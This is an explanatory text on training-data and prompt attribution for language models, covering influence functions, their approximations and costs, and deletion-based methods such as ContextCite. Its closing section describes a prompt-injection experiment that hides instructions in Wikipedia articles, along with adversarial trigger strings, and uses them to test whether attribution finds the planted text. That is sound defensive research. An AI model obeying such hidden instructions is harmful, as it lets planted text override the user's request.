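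The estimate is too small because it uses the curvature of the full dataset, which still includes the 10. Without the 10, the curvature is three quarters as large, and dividing −1.5 by ¾ gives the true change, −2. For the mean of n numbers, the formula gives (n − 1)/n of the true change, so with a million numbers the error would be negligible.

A curved target adds another error. Let f be the loss on a new number, 5. Its gradient at θ = 4 is −1, so the formula predicts that removing the 10 raises this loss by 1.5. The loss actually rises by 4, from 0.5 to 4.5. Even if θ had shifted by only the estimated −1.5, the loss would have risen by 2.625, because the loss curves upwards and the formula approximates it with a straight line.

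### How language models break the assumptions

The derivation assumes that training reached a minimum. Language model developers stop earlier, because reaching one would be expensive and would overfit the data, so the gradient ∇J(θ̂) is not zero. Koh and Liang show that this need not ruin the ranking of training examples when the model is close to a minimum. One optimisation step from the current parameters is approximately the sum of what the influence formula gives and a term that is the same whichever example gets the extra weight.

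The derivation also assumes that the loss curves upwards in every direction, so that the Hessian has an inverse. Models with many parameters usually have many equally good solutions. Suppose we split θ into two parameters, a and b, and the model predicts a + b. The four numbers then determine only that a + b = 4. The Hessian is a two-by-two matrix of ones, which has no inverse, and removing the 10 changes a by an amount that depends on where training starts. The usual fix is damping, which adds a small number λ to each diagonal entry of the Hessian. With a very small λ, the formula predicts a change of about −0.75 in each of a and b.

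Negative curvature causes a worse problem. If the loss curves downwards in some direction, the formula moves the parameters the wrong way in that direction, so giving an example more weight appears to make the model worse at it.

The change in weight must also be small. One document among a billion meets this condition, but a publisher's whole archive may not. Even a small change can have a disproportionate effect if it tips the model into learning something differently. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) adapted influence functions to large models in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*. They expect the method to miss the formation of complex circuits and large reorganisations of what a model has learned.

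Finally, the formula describes one training stage with one loss, whereas a chatbot goes through pretraining and then fine-tuning. Grosse and colleagues computed influence for the pretrained model only, even when the answer they were studying came from a fine-tuned assistant. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived a formula for both stages in *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization*. It treats fine-tuning as if its loss included a penalty

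(α/2) ‖θ − θ_pre‖²

for moving away from the pretrained parameters θ_pre. The calculation then has two steps: removing a document shifts the pretrained parameters, and that shift carries over to the fine-tuned ones. Each step needs its own inverse Hessian.

In the example of the mean, fine-tuning the pretrained value of 4 on the single number 6, with α = 1, gives 5. Removing the 10 from the pretraining data lowers the pretrained value by 2 and the fine-tuned value by 1, or by 1.5 if α = 3. The real fine-tuning run had no such penalty, so the analyst has to choose α afterwards, and the scores depend on the choice. Bao and colleagues defend the penalty by arguing that fine-tuned parameters usually stay close to the pretrained ones. That assumption seems less safe for models that go through long later stages of training.

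### A more local question

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) examined in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* why influence estimates for neural networks differ from the results of retraining. They split the difference into five parts:

- Retraining starts from scratch and may end at a different minimum, while the formula starts from the trained model.
- Damping holds the parameters close to their trained values.
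- If the original training stopped early, a longer run also improves the model on all the other examples.
- The formula replaces a curved response with a straight line.
- Software solves the equations only approximately.

Bae and colleagues measured each part of the difference on networks for several tasks, including a small language model, by deleting 20 random examples one at a time. The starting point, the damping and the unfinished training accounted for most of the difference. They interpret these three as evidence that influence functions measure something different from what people had assumed, rather than as calculation errors.

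They call the answer to that question the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). Let θˢ be the parameters at the end of training, whether or not they are a minimum, and let h(θ, x) be the model's output for input x. The PBRF gives the parameters that minimise

(1/n) Σ D(h(θ, xᵢ), h(θˢ, xᵢ)) + ε L(z, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θˢ‖²

The first term penalises changes in the model's predictions on the training data, the second changes the weight of example z, and the third keeps the parameters near θˢ. D is the Bregman divergence. For a loss ℓ that depends on the output, it is

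D(u, v) = ℓ(u) − ℓ(v) − ∇ℓ(v)·(u − v)

This is how far the loss at u lies above the tangent line to the loss curve at v. For the loss ½(θ − x)², it is half the squared distance between the two outputs. For a language model's usual loss, minimizing it has the same effect as training on the model's own predicted probabilities instead of the real next tokens. The finished model already matches its own predictions, so it is at the minimum when ε = 0, no matter how early training stopped.

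Suppose that in the example of the mean, training stopped at 3.5, before reaching 4. Training to the end without the 10 gives 2, a change of −1.5. This change combines a fall of 2 from removing the 10 with a rise of 0.5 from the extra training. The PBRF leaves out the extra training. Without damping, which this example does not need, the PBRF gives 1.33, a change of −2.17. The influence formula approximates this change as ¼ × (3.5 − 10) = −1.625.

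Repeating the earlier derivation for the PBRF gives almost the same formula, with G + λI in place of the Hessian, where I is the identity matrix. G, the Gauss-Newton Hessian, keeps the curvature of the loss with respect to the model's outputs but treats the outputs as a linear function of the parameters. G never has negative curvature for the usual losses, and the damping λ makes G + λI invertible. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, presents this version as a remedy for the original formula's poor performance in practice. On five small image classifiers, Bae and colleagues found that influence estimates had correlations of 0.81 to 0.99 with the PBRF, but only −0.55 to 0.45 with retraining from scratch.

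Whether the PBRF is a good substitute for retraining depends on what someone wants to know. *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models* (2026) calls the PBRF "prediction-constrained influence" and describes it as suitable for explaining a single prediction, because the explanation loses its meaning once the model has changed enough to predict something else. The PBRF also suits a search for mislabelled examples, which does not require the exact effect of retraining. But a publisher may want to know whether a model would have produced a passage without training on the publisher's archive. That question concerns a different training run, and the PBRF only describes small adjustments to the existing model. Grosse and colleagues tested their estimates against the PBRF and left open how well the PBRF itself captures what people want to know about training.

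### The arithmetic for 70 billion parameters

Answering even the approximate question takes a lot of computing resources for a large model. The table gives the storage needed for a model with 70 billion parameters, at 2 bytes per number.

| What to store | How many numbers | Size |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient | 7 × 10¹⁰ | 140 gigabytes |
| The full Hessian | 4.9 × 10²¹ | about 10²² bytes |
| Gradients for a billion documents | 7 × 10¹⁹ | 140 exabytes |
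| The same gradients, projected to 65,536 numbers each | 6.6 × 10¹³ | 131 terabytes |

The full Hessian would take up about 10,000 exabytes, or 10 billion terabytes. Inverting it would take about 3 × 10³² operations, since the number of operations is proportional to the cube of the number of parameters. A computer that performs 10¹⁸ operations per second would need about eleven million years.

Influence methods don't have to construct the full Hessian, however. Software can multiply the Hessian by a vector with about as much computation as a gradient takes, and Koh and Liang used repeated products to approximate H⁻¹∇f. They did this once for each query and then multiplied the result by each training gradient. But Grosse and colleagues note that an accurate approximation often takes thousands of these products.

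The training gradients would remain a problem even if the Hessian took no compute. Computing them for the whole corpus takes as much compute as pretraining, which Grosse and colleagues said in 2023 would cost millions of dollars, and a simple implementation repeats this for every query. Saving full gradients to disk does not help, because loading them takes longer than computing them again. One alternative is to compute gradients only for the 10,000 documents that share the most distinctive words with the query. This avoids nearly all the computation but misses documents that are related in meaning but use different words. Another is to compress the gradients of many queries so that they fit in memory together, then compare each training gradient with all of them before discarding it.

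### Simplifying the curvature with EK-FAC

Grosse and colleagues avoid the repeated products with an approximation called EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). It treats the network's layers as independent, which splits the matrix into one block per layer. The blocks are still far too large. A layer with 8,000 inputs and 30,000 outputs has 240 million weights, so its block has about 5.8 × 10¹⁶ entries.

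The structure of the gradient allows a further reduction. Each weight connects one input to one output, and its gradient for a single token is the input's value times the gradient at the output. Each entry of the block describes how two weights interact, so it is an average of the product of two inputs and two output gradients. The approximation averages the product of the inputs and the product of the output gradients separately, then multiplies the two averages. The layer then needs only a table for pairs of inputs, with 64 million entries, and a table for pairs of outputs, with 900 million. Inverting these two tables is enough to invert the block.

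The average of a product equals the product of the averages only when the two quantities are uncorrelated. If both are 1 for half the tokens and 3 for the other half, the average product is 5 and the product of the averages is 4. The eigenvalue correction reduces this error by keeping the main directions of curvature that the two tables imply but remeasuring the curvature along each one from sampled gradients. This adds 240 million numbers for the example layer, so the approximation takes about five times as much memory as the layer's weights.

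EK-FAC ignores interactions between layers and some interactions within them. Grosse and colleagues also applied it only to the multilayer perceptron layers, which process each token separately, and held the attention layers, which pass information between tokens, fixed. The perceptron layers contain most of the parameters, but this approach leaves out influence that passes through the attention weights. EK-FAC also doesn't reduce the number of training gradients.

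### Shrinking or dropping parts of the formula

Random projection makes the gradients small enough to store. It replaces a gradient's 70 billion numbers with a much shorter list of random weighted sums of them, using the same weights for every document. Dot products between the short lists approximate those between the full gradients. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) used 65,536 numbers per document, the figure in the table above. The software computes each document's list once and can reuse it for every later query.

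Projection adds noise to the scores. With an ordinary random projection to 65,536 dimensions, the dot product of two gradients of length 1 has a typical error of about 1/√65,536, or 0.004. That is small for a single pair, but among a billion unrelated documents, about one should score above 0.023 by chance. A document with a real but weak connection may therefore be hard to tell from the highest-scoring unrelated ones. Pan, Ye and colleagues (2025) argue in *DAUNCE* that projection inevitably discards information and often makes attribution less accurate.

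Longer lists reduce the noise but take more storage and need a larger curvature matrix. Li, Le and colleagues (2026) calculate in *LoRIF* that projecting a single layer's gradient in the small model GPT-2 to about 150,000 numbers requires a curvature matrix of more than 80 gigabytes. Their method arranges each layer's projected gradient as a table and stores it approximately as one column times one row, so a 256 by 256 table takes 512 numbers instead of 65,536. It also keeps only the strongest directions of curvature. Both steps lose detail, but they save enough space to allow longer lists, which *LoRIF* reports can more than make up for the loss.

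Gradient similarity drops the Hessian and scores a document by the dot product of its gradient with the query's. It requires the least computation of these methods, but it ignores how strongly the rest of the training data constrains each parameter. Suppose a model has two parameters, the loss has a curvature of 100 along the first and 1 along the second, and the query gradient is (1, 1). A document with gradient (10, 0) has a similarity of 10, and one with gradient (0, 2) has a similarity of 2. Dividing each score by the curvature along the corresponding parameter gives 0.1 and 2, which reverses the order. The first document has the larger gradient, but many other documents already constrain the parameter it affects, so removing it changes little.

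Koh and Liang observed this kind of error in a model that distinguishes handwritten ones from sevens. Without the Hessian, every training image with the same label as the test image appeared to help the prediction, although many harmed it. Some methods use a partial correction, dividing each component of the gradient by its typical size. Chang and colleagues also scale every gradient to the same length, so that documents with unusually large gradients don't appear at the top for every query. But a document with a large gradient may have changed the model more, and scaling removes that information.

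Pan and colleagues estimate influence without computing the Hessian. They fine-tune slightly perturbed copies of the model and check whether the losses on a training example and a query rise and fall together across the copies. They show that this covariance approximates the influence formula on average. The estimate has sampling noise, however. With 100 copies, two unrelated examples would typically have a correlation of about 0.1, positive or negative, which could hide a weak influence.

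### Differentiating through the training run

Unrolling follows a document's effect through the training run and does not assume that training ended at a minimum. At step t, with learning rate η, an update on example z moves the parameters by −η∇L(z, θₜ). Every later step changes that displacement. If Hₛ is the Hessian of the loss at step s, a small displacement δ becomes

δ → (I − ηHₛ) δ

Multiplying these factors from step t to the end gives the effect on the final parameters.

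Suppose the single-number model's estimate is 3 when training reaches the number 10, with a learning rate of 0.1. The update raises the estimate by 0.7. Each later step shrinks that difference by a tenth, so only about 0.085 remains after 20 more steps. The number would affect the final estimate more if it came last, but the influence formula cannot represent this because it does not include the order of the data.

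Unrolling can also cover fine-tuning as well as pretraining, because fine-tuning adds more steps to the same process. But an exact calculation needs the parameters at every step. A 70-billion-parameter model trained for a million steps would require about 140 petabytes of saved parameters, plus a record of which documents went into each step. *LoRIF* lists several methods that instead use a few saved checkpoints, the history of updates or an approximate form of unrolling. These methods lose the detail between checkpoints. They also need records that a developer may not have kept, and that outsiders rarely have even when the final weights are public.

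### A fact stated in a thousand documents

Suppose 1,000 training documents state that amoxicillin is a penicillin, and a model trained on k of them answers correctly with probability k/(k + 10). This formula is invented, but it has the relevant property that each additional document raises that probability by less than the one before.

With all 1,000 documents, the probability is 0.990. Removing any one of them lowers it by about 0.00001, and removing all of them lowers it by 0.990. An accurate influence score for each document would be close to zero, even though the group accounts for nearly all of the probability. That score correctly measures the effect of removing one document, but it can't be used to tell a document that states the fact from one that has nothing to do with the answer.

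Once a model predicts a statement almost perfectly, the loss on another copy of it is nearly flat, so that copy's training gradient, which the influence formula uses, is small. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how language models learn grammar, lists redundancy among the limitations of influence functions, which may not detect an effect that appears only when a group of sentences is missing.

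### Group influence and Data Shapley

Group influence is the effect of removing a whole set of documents together. The standard estimate adds up the individual scores, because the formula multiplies every training gradient by the same inverse Hessian. In the example, the sum is about 0.01, a hundredth of the real effect. Summing the effects of adding each document, rather than removing it, would overestimate the total. The first document to state the fact raises the probability from 0 to 0.09, and multiplying that by 1,000 gives 91, which is impossible because a probability can't exceed 1.

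The same weakness appears without duplicates in the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10. If we remove both 3 and 10, the summed estimate of the change is ¼ × (1 − 6) = −1.25. The mean actually falls from 4 to 1.5, a change of −2.5, so the estimate is half the real change, whereas it was three quarters when we removed only the 10. Bae and colleagues likewise found that the error of the straight-line approximation grew sharply as they removed more examples.

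Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Groups Don't Move as One* that a group's scores can sum to nearly zero either because all its documents have weak effects or because strong effects cancel. They measure the spread of the scores within a group, divide the group into clusters and adjust how much each cluster contributes to the estimate. In their tests on small models, this predicted the PBRF better than the plain sum.

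In *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026) approximate the target with a curve instead of a straight line, which adds an interaction term for every pair of documents. For a simple classifier, they prove that adding two similar examples helps less than their separate scores would lead one to expect if the examples have the same label, and more if the labels differ. In the earlier example of a loss on the number 5, this kind of correction raises the predicted increase from 1.5 to 2.625, which is below the true value of 4 because the estimated parameter shift is still too small.

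Corrections of this kind help with moderate redundancy but not with a fact stated a thousand times. For the curve k/(k + 10), a second-order estimate from k = 1,000 doubles the predicted effect of removing all the documents from about 0.01 to about 0.02, but the real effect is 0.99. The shape of the curve near the full dataset gives almost no information about the steep part near zero. An analyst also has to know which documents belong to the group, including paraphrases and translations. If the analyst finds and removes only 900 of the 1,000, the probability stays at 0.91 because of the other 100, and the group looks unimportant.

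Data Shapley applies the Shapley values from the previous section to training data, averaging each document's effect over all the orders in which documents could be added. A document makes a large difference in the orders where it comes before any other document that states the fact. In the example, the 1,000 documents share the total effect of 0.99 equally, so each has a value of 0.00099, about a hundred times the effect of removing one document. The values add up to the effect of the whole group, and the analyst does not have to identify the group in advance.

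An exact calculation needs a separate training run for every possible subset of the data, or about a million runs for only 20 documents. Sampling reduces the number of runs, but Pan and colleagues still consider such retraining methods infeasible for large datasets and models. Grouping a billion documents by publisher, with 20 publishers in total, would make the number of runs manageable for a small model, but hardly for one whose training costs millions of dollars.

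Data Shapley also measures something different from group influence. It divides credit, which suits a scheme for paying the owners of the data, but we can't tell from a value of 0.00099 whether the model would give the same answer without a particular publisher's documents. Much of the average comes from models trained on small parts of the corpus, which nobody would deploy. The values also depend on how often others have copied a document. If 999 websites reproduced an article, the original would receive a thousandth of the credit, the same as each copy, even though none of the copies would exist without it. For a question about one publisher or source, group removal is the more direct test, provided that someone can find the whole group and afford to retrain the model.

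## What perturbation experiments show about prompt attribution

Researchers can check prompt attributions by experiment, even on models with billions of parameters. To test the effect of a sentence in the prompt, they only have to remove it and run the model again, whereas removing a publisher's archive from the training data requires retraining the model.

The usual check is a deletion test. An attribution method ranks the parts of a prompt x, and the experimenter removes the k parts with the highest scores and measures how far the log-probability of the original answer y falls:

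drop(k) = log p(y | x) − log p(y | x without the top k parts)

Removing any five sentences from a short prompt may change the answer, so experimenters compare the effect of removing the five top-ranked sentences with that of removing five random ones, or the five that another method ranks highest. If one ranking is better than another, removing its top five sentences affects the answer more.

In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) added a stricter test, the linear datamodeling score. They delete random sets of sentences, add up the attribution scores of the sentences that remain, and calculate the rank correlation between these sums and the answer's actual probabilities after the deletions. The test is stricter because a method has to predict the effects of random deletions, whereas it can do well on the first test by finding one decisive sentence.

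### ContextCite step by step

ContextCite explains answers that a model bases on a supplied text, such as a Wikipedia article. It looks for the sentences that led to a statement, whether or not they support it. If a model misreads a sentence and makes a false claim, a search for supporting evidence may find nothing, but ContextCite should find the misread sentence. The procedure has four steps:

1. Split the text into sentences and keep each one with probability one half.
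2. Give the model the shortened text and the question, and compute the probability p of the original answer.
3. Convert p to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)). Probabilities cannot go below 0 or above 1, which makes them awkward to fit with a straight line, while log-odds can take any value.
4. After n such runs, fit a weighted sum of the sentences to the n log-odds, and use each sentence's weight as its score.

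Let vᵢⱼ be 1 if run i kept sentence j and 0 if it did not, and let gᵢ be the log-odds in that run. The fit chooses a constant b and weights wⱼ that minimise

(1/2n) Σ (gᵢ − b − Σ wⱼvᵢⱼ)² + λ Σ |wⱼ|

The first term measures the error of the fit. The second, called a LASSO penalty, shrinks the weights and sets most of them to exactly zero. Without it, 32 runs could not determine the weights of 98 sentences, because infinitely many sets of weights would fit the data perfectly.

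The antibiotic example shows where the weights come from. Suppose that only the allergy and infection sentences affect the probability of azithromycin.

| Sentences kept | Probability of azithromycin | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Allergy and infection | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Infection only | 0.30 | −0.85 |
| Allergy only | 0.10 | −2.20 |
| Neither | 0.02 | −3.89 |

If the four combinations come up equally often, each weight is the average effect of adding that sentence. The allergy adds 1.25 when the infection is present and 1.70 when it is absent, so its weight is about 1.47. The infection's weight is about 2.82. With λ = 0.01, the value Cohen-Wang and colleagues used, the penalty reduces both weights by 0.04. The weighted sum closely approximates the model here. Before the penalty, it predicts a probability of 0.63 for the full record, and the model gives 0.60.

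Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that real answers often depend on only a few sentences. In one example, Llama-3-8B used a 98-sentence text to answer a question about the weather in Antarctica. The fit to 32 runs gave most of the weight to two sentences, and the effect of removing both was close to the sum of the effects of removing each one alone.

The ContextCite paper tested its method on Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, with up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets: questions about a single Wikipedia article, questions that require facts from several documents, and summaries of news articles. The source texts averaged 166, 42 and 32 sentences, respectively. The paper compared ContextCite with four other methods: deleting one sentence at a time, adding up the model's attention weights, measuring the size of the gradient, and comparing each sentence's meaning with the answer's. With 32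 runs of the model, ContextCite matched or beat all four on both tests, and using up to 256 runs could improve its results further.

Deleting one sentence at a time always finds the single sentence whose removal lowers the answer's log-probability most. But it needs a run for every sentence, and the longest Wikipedia article had 872. The number of runs ContextCite needs does not have to grow in proportion to the number of sentences, provided that few of them matter. An answer that depended slightly on each of 872 sentences would need many more than 32 runs. Each run also takes fairly little compute, because the model only rescores an existing answer. One pass over a shortened text gives the probability of every token in the answer, so the same 32 runs can be used to attribute every sentence in the answer.

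Cohen-Wang and colleagues also tried using the scores to catch errors, reasoning that an answer is less likely to be right if the sentences it was based on don't support it. They showed Llama-3-8B only the highest-scoring sentences and asked whether its own answer followed from them. On 1,000 questions from each of two datasets, its replies separated right answers from wrong ones substantially better than when it saw the whole text. This is useful in practice but weak evidence that the scores are accurate, because the comparison was only with the full text, and any method that reduced a long text to its relevant sentences might have helped.

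### Sentences that work together

Random deletion also detects some repetition that one-at-a-time deletion misses. If the patient's record mentions the allergy twice, both mentions disappear in about 8 of 32 random runs, and the log-odds then fall by 1.25. The fit gives each mention a weight of about 0.63. This stops working as the number of mentions grows. With ten mentions, each run has a 1 in 1,024 chance of removing them all, so 32 runs will almost certainly never do so.

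Now suppose the model needs two different sentences to reach its answer, and the log-odds fall by 1.25 if either is missing. The fit again gives each a weight of 0.63. A reader therefore cannot tell from the weights whether deleting one sentence would change nothing or remove the whole effect.

An interaction term distinguishes the two cases:

log-odds ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + w₁₂v₁v₂

Here w₁₂ is −1.25 when either sentence is enough and +1.25 when both are necessary. The difficulty is the number of possible interactions, since a text of 98 sentences has 4,753 pairs and 152,096 triples.

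*SPEX* (2025), by Kang, Butler and colleagues, handles this by assuming that only a few interactions matter. It chooses its deletions with techniques from error-correcting codes, so it can find those few without testing every possible interaction. This extends interaction analysis from about 20 parts of an input to about 1,000, but it can take tens of thousands of runs. *ProxySPEX* (2025), from largely the same group, relies on the observation that important large interactions usually contain important smaller ones. It fits decision trees to the results of random deletions and extracts the interactions from the trees, which takes about a tenth as many runs. Both papers report that including interactions reproduced the model's outputs up to about 20% more faithfully than separate scores did. That improvement is worth the extra runs when an answer combines facts from several places. It matters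 less for answers like the one about Antarctica, where separate weights already fit well.

### How much better than simple deletion?

MExGen, the method by Monteiro Paes and colleagues that scores sentences first and then breaks up a few of them, works with or without log-probabilities. In their test, they removed the highest-ranked parts of the prompt until 20% of its tokens were gone, recording the change in the answer as they went. The table gives the area under the curve of that change, where higher is better. C-LIME and L-SHAP are the versions of LIME and Shapley values described earlier that need fewer model runs. PartitionSHAP, the default method for text in the SHAP software, was allowed about as many model runs as whichever of the two used more.

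| Task and model | C-LIME | L-SHAP | One part at a time | PartitionSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence summaries, DistilBart | 14.7 | 14.7 | 14.1 | 10.7 |
| One-sentence summaries, Flan-UL2 | 21.3 | 21.2 | 18.4 | 20.0 |
| Longer news summaries, DistilBart | 13.5 | 14.7 | 13.2 | 9.7 |
| Longer news summaries, Flan-UL2 | 31.7 | 30.8 | 28.3 | 30.7 |
| Reading comprehension, Flan-T5-Large | 61.2 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 59.4 |

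Scores are comparable only within a row. Monteiro Paes and colleagues write that C-LIME consistently did best, but L-SHAP scored higher on DistilBart's longer summaries. C-LIME beats PartitionSHAP clearly on DistilBart (306 million parameters) but only slightly on Flan-UL2 (20 billion). Deleting one part at a time, the simplest procedure, comes within 1.5 points of the best method in three of the five rows, so it finds much of what the other methods find. The samples were small, with 100 texts for each summary dataset and 200 reading-comprehension questions.

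*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) applied the L-SHAP version of the method to three newer models, Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, scoring the sentences of a passage and then the words of the highest-scoring sentence. These models have about seven or eight billion parameters and their answers were short, so this setting is still far from a leading commercial chatbot writing a long reply.

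### Methods that read the network

An analyst with access to the weights can avoid repeated runs by using layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes an output token's score backwards through the network. At each layer, a rule divides the score among the layer's inputs according to their contributions, keeping the total the same. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists the choice of rule as one of the assumptions that determine what the scores mean.

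The original rules did not suit attention layers, which multiply computed quantities by one another. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat et al., 2024) introduced rules for these layers and reported more faithful scores than existing methods on models including Llama 2 and Mixtral 8x7B. The calculation takes about as much computation as one gradient, far less than hundreds of deletions, but separate scores for each of 300 output tokens still require 300 backward passes.

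Deletion tests remain necessary for such methods, because a calculation that uses the weights can still produce scores that have little to do with them. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues showed this for image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and recomputed the saliency maps. Some methods produced nearly the same maps as before, so those maps could not have explained what the network had learned. A method must pass this check, but passing does not show that its scores are right. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* also describes attacks that can produce almost any attribution map while barely changing the model's prediction.

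Researchers have had a similar argument over whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. These weights record how strongly a network draws on each earlier token when it processes the current one. Shilpika and colleagues recount a 2019 finding by Jain and Wallace that attention weights often correlated weakly with other measures of importance, and that very different weights could yield similar predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that the answer depends on how one defines and tests an explanation. In the ContextCite experiments on generated text, average attention performed nearly as well as ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini, so someone using it on a new model would first have to run deletion tests to see whether it works.

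### Explaining a model through its text alone

Two recent methods produce scores from text alone. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* trains a stand-in for the target model. The stand-in learns from the target's prompts and replies to assign a low number, called the energy, to pairs that belong together. Its training data also includes false pairs for contrast. Some contain replies by people or other models, and others join part of a prompt to part of a reply to a different prompt.

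A second, smaller network then learns to select prompt sentences for a given sentence of the reply. Its training minimises

E(selected sentences, reply sentence) − E(remaining sentences, reply sentence) + a penalty on the amount selected

where E is the stand-in's energy. The selected sentences should fit the reply sentence well and the leftover ones should fit it badly. After training, the network can score a new prompt without sending anything to the target model.

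Training the stand-in takes 20,000 calls to the target. The paper compares this with a version of LIME that uses 1,000 calls per prompt, so the stand-in saves calls after 20 prompts. This comparison favors the stand-in, because C-LIME also works with text alone and would use far fewer calls than that version of LIME. At ten altered prompts per sentence, C-LIME would use about 150 calls for the paper's average prompt of 15 sentences, and the stand-in would save calls only after about 133 prompts.

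The resulting scores explain the behavior of the stand-in, which has learned which sentences tend to accompany which replies. It can learn this without observing what the target model writes when a sentence is missing. The training procedure can include such observations, but the paper calls that step optional for standard benchmarks and describes the method as observational rather than causal. In one example, a user wrote "fuel octane" and then asked what would happen if they put a certain fuel in their Nissan Versa. The method gave "fuel octane" a score of 0.88 and the question 0.12. GPT-4o-Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to score the same sentences, both gave the question 0.70 and "fuel octane" 0. Comparing these scores cannot settle which sentence mattered, but deleting each sentence in turn and running the target model again would.

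The paper does report deletion tests on another task, in which a model turned a list of facts into a short biography. The target model wrote one biography from the selected facts and another from the remaining facts. Each was scored on how well it preserved the original sentence. The table shows the first score minus the second for Llama-3.1-8B under three ways of scoring.

| Method | Entailment | Similarity of meaning | Log-likelihood |
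|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | −0.244 | −0.107 | −0.180 |
| String matching | 0.060 | 0.240 | 0.725 |
| LIME with text only | 0.131 | 0.301 | 0.421 |
| Stand-in | 0.108 | 0.023 | 0.124 |

In every column, the stand-in beats random selection but does worse than LIME, which experiments on the target directly. So the stand-in does capture something real about the target. String matching looks only for shared wording and uses no information about the model, yet it scores best on log-likelihood by a wide margin. This task is easy for string matching because a biography written from a list of facts repeats much of their wording.

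The gap also depends on how many sentences a method selects. The random baseline picks only a few facts, so the remaining ones usually still contain what the model needs, and the gap is negative. A method that selected more sentences could raise its gap without ranking them any better. Tests that remove a fixed number of sentences avoid this problem. The entailment score also ignores the verdict "neutral" and considers only "entailed" and "contradicted", so a biography that never mentions a fact may still appear to preserve it.

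The method by Rauba and colleagues replaces a token with close neighbours and compares samples of the target model's replies. A separate model measures how similar the replies are, but the method still explains the target model because all the replies come from it. The method lacks a test of whether its rankings are right. Rauba and colleagues argue that the task is too new for benchmark comparisons, and they offer examples and checks of their design choices instead.

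One of those checks compared word rankings across seven models. The rank correlation was only 0.14 between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, at most 0.44 for any pair, and slightly negative for several pairs. Rauba and colleagues interpret the low agreement as evidence that the method detects real differences between models, but it could also come from noise. In their clinical example, none of the five highest-ranked words had a statistically significant effect on the output, and a ranking of effects that small would vary by chance. The correlation between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 stabilized as they drew more samples, which reduces this concern but does not show that the stable ranking is correct. Comparing two rankings from the same model, each based on separate samples, would show how much of the disagreement is noise.

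### Long reasoning and agents

Most of these experiments used replies of a few sentences. The choice between rescoring and regenerating matters more for longer outputs. When ContextCite explains one sentence of a reply, it keeps the earlier sentences fixed, so it misses any influence the prompt had through them.

Regenerating the reply after each deletion would capture this indirect influence. With a 10,000-token reasoning trace, 32 deletions would require generating 320,000 tokens, and more if the analyst took several samples per deletion to account for chance. Walker and Ewetz's attribution graphs estimate indirect influence without regenerating the reply, but they rely on the simplifications described earlier.

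Perturbation experiments are also difficult with agents, which are models that take actions such as opening web pages or running programs. Suppose an agent reads one page, follows a link to a second and then sends an email. If we delete a sentence from the first page and run the agent again, it may never open the second page. We would learn that the sentence affected the email, but we could not compare the effects of the second page's sentences across the two runs. If we instead keep the record of actions fixed, we can score every sentence, but only for its direct effect on the email.

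### Are the altered prompts too strange?

Deletion tests assume that the answer changes because information is missing, but it may also change because the prompt no longer makes sense. A biography with half its sentences deleted might begin with "He also won the second match", and the model's probabilities would then partly reflect the incoherence of the text. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists such unnatural inputs among the common causes of misleading attributions.

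Removing whole sentences helps because most of the remaining text is still grammatical. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also kept a document's title whenever at least one of its sentences remained. Monteiro Paes and colleagues stayed closer to the original prompt by removing at most three parts at once. The altered prompts are more natural but less informative about repetition, because a fact stated four times never disappears completely. Removing a random half of the parts produces less natural prompts that are more informative about repetition.

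Another remedy is to fill the gap with plausible words. Monteiro Paes and colleagues have tried this with BERT, an earlier language model, and have so far seen no measurable benefit over leaving the gap empty. This suggests that strange prompts did not distort their results much. For small classifiers, researchers have also retrained the model on altered inputs so that it is familiar with them. Retraining a large language model would be very expensive, and would mean testing the scores on a different model from the one that gave the answer.

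The objection that removing text creates unrealistic prompts is more serious for some questions than for others. To find out whether a chatbot would have made the same claim without a certain document, someone can remove the document and run the prompt again. A user might really have sent the shortened prompt, so the result directly answers the question. The objection is much stronger for single words, because removing one often leaves a sentence that nobody would write.

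### When the test and the method share a target

A method that measures falls in log-probability has an advantage when the test does the same. Monteiro Paes and colleagues checked this by computing attribution scores with several targets and testing each set on several measures. The target that matched the test usually gave the best scores. Log-probability worked well as a target on every measure, and they recommend it where it is available. In some of their tests, C-LIME also beat PartitionSHAP on log-probability when C-LIME's target was text similarity. This is stronger evidence for C-LIME because the test favoured PartitionSHAP.

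*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* calls log-likelihood tests circular for this reason and treats entailment as its gold standard. That choice affects which method comes out ahead, because entailment is the only one of its three measures on which the surrogate beats string matching. A shared target is not a fault if an analyst wants to know what affects an answer's log-probability, since a method that measures this well should score best. But a high score is not evidence about other questions, such as which facts determined the meaning of the answer. Reporting several measures, as both papers do, lets readers see whether a ranking of methods holds when the target changes.

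### Planted causes

Researchers cannot check attribution scores against the true reasons for a model's answer, because those reasons are unknown. A deletion test shows how the answer changes when part of the prompt is removed, but not which internal process produced the original answer. Researchers can get closer to such a check by inserting a sentence that demonstrably changes the answer. A good attribution method should rank that sentence first.

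Cohen-Wang and colleagues did this with prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a text to take control of the model's reply. They hid some hand-written instructions in Wikipedia articles, for example telling the model to mention a particular topic. For other attacks, a program searched for strings of characters that would trigger an unwanted reply. They report that ContextCite ranked the planted text first more than 95% of the time for both kinds of attack.

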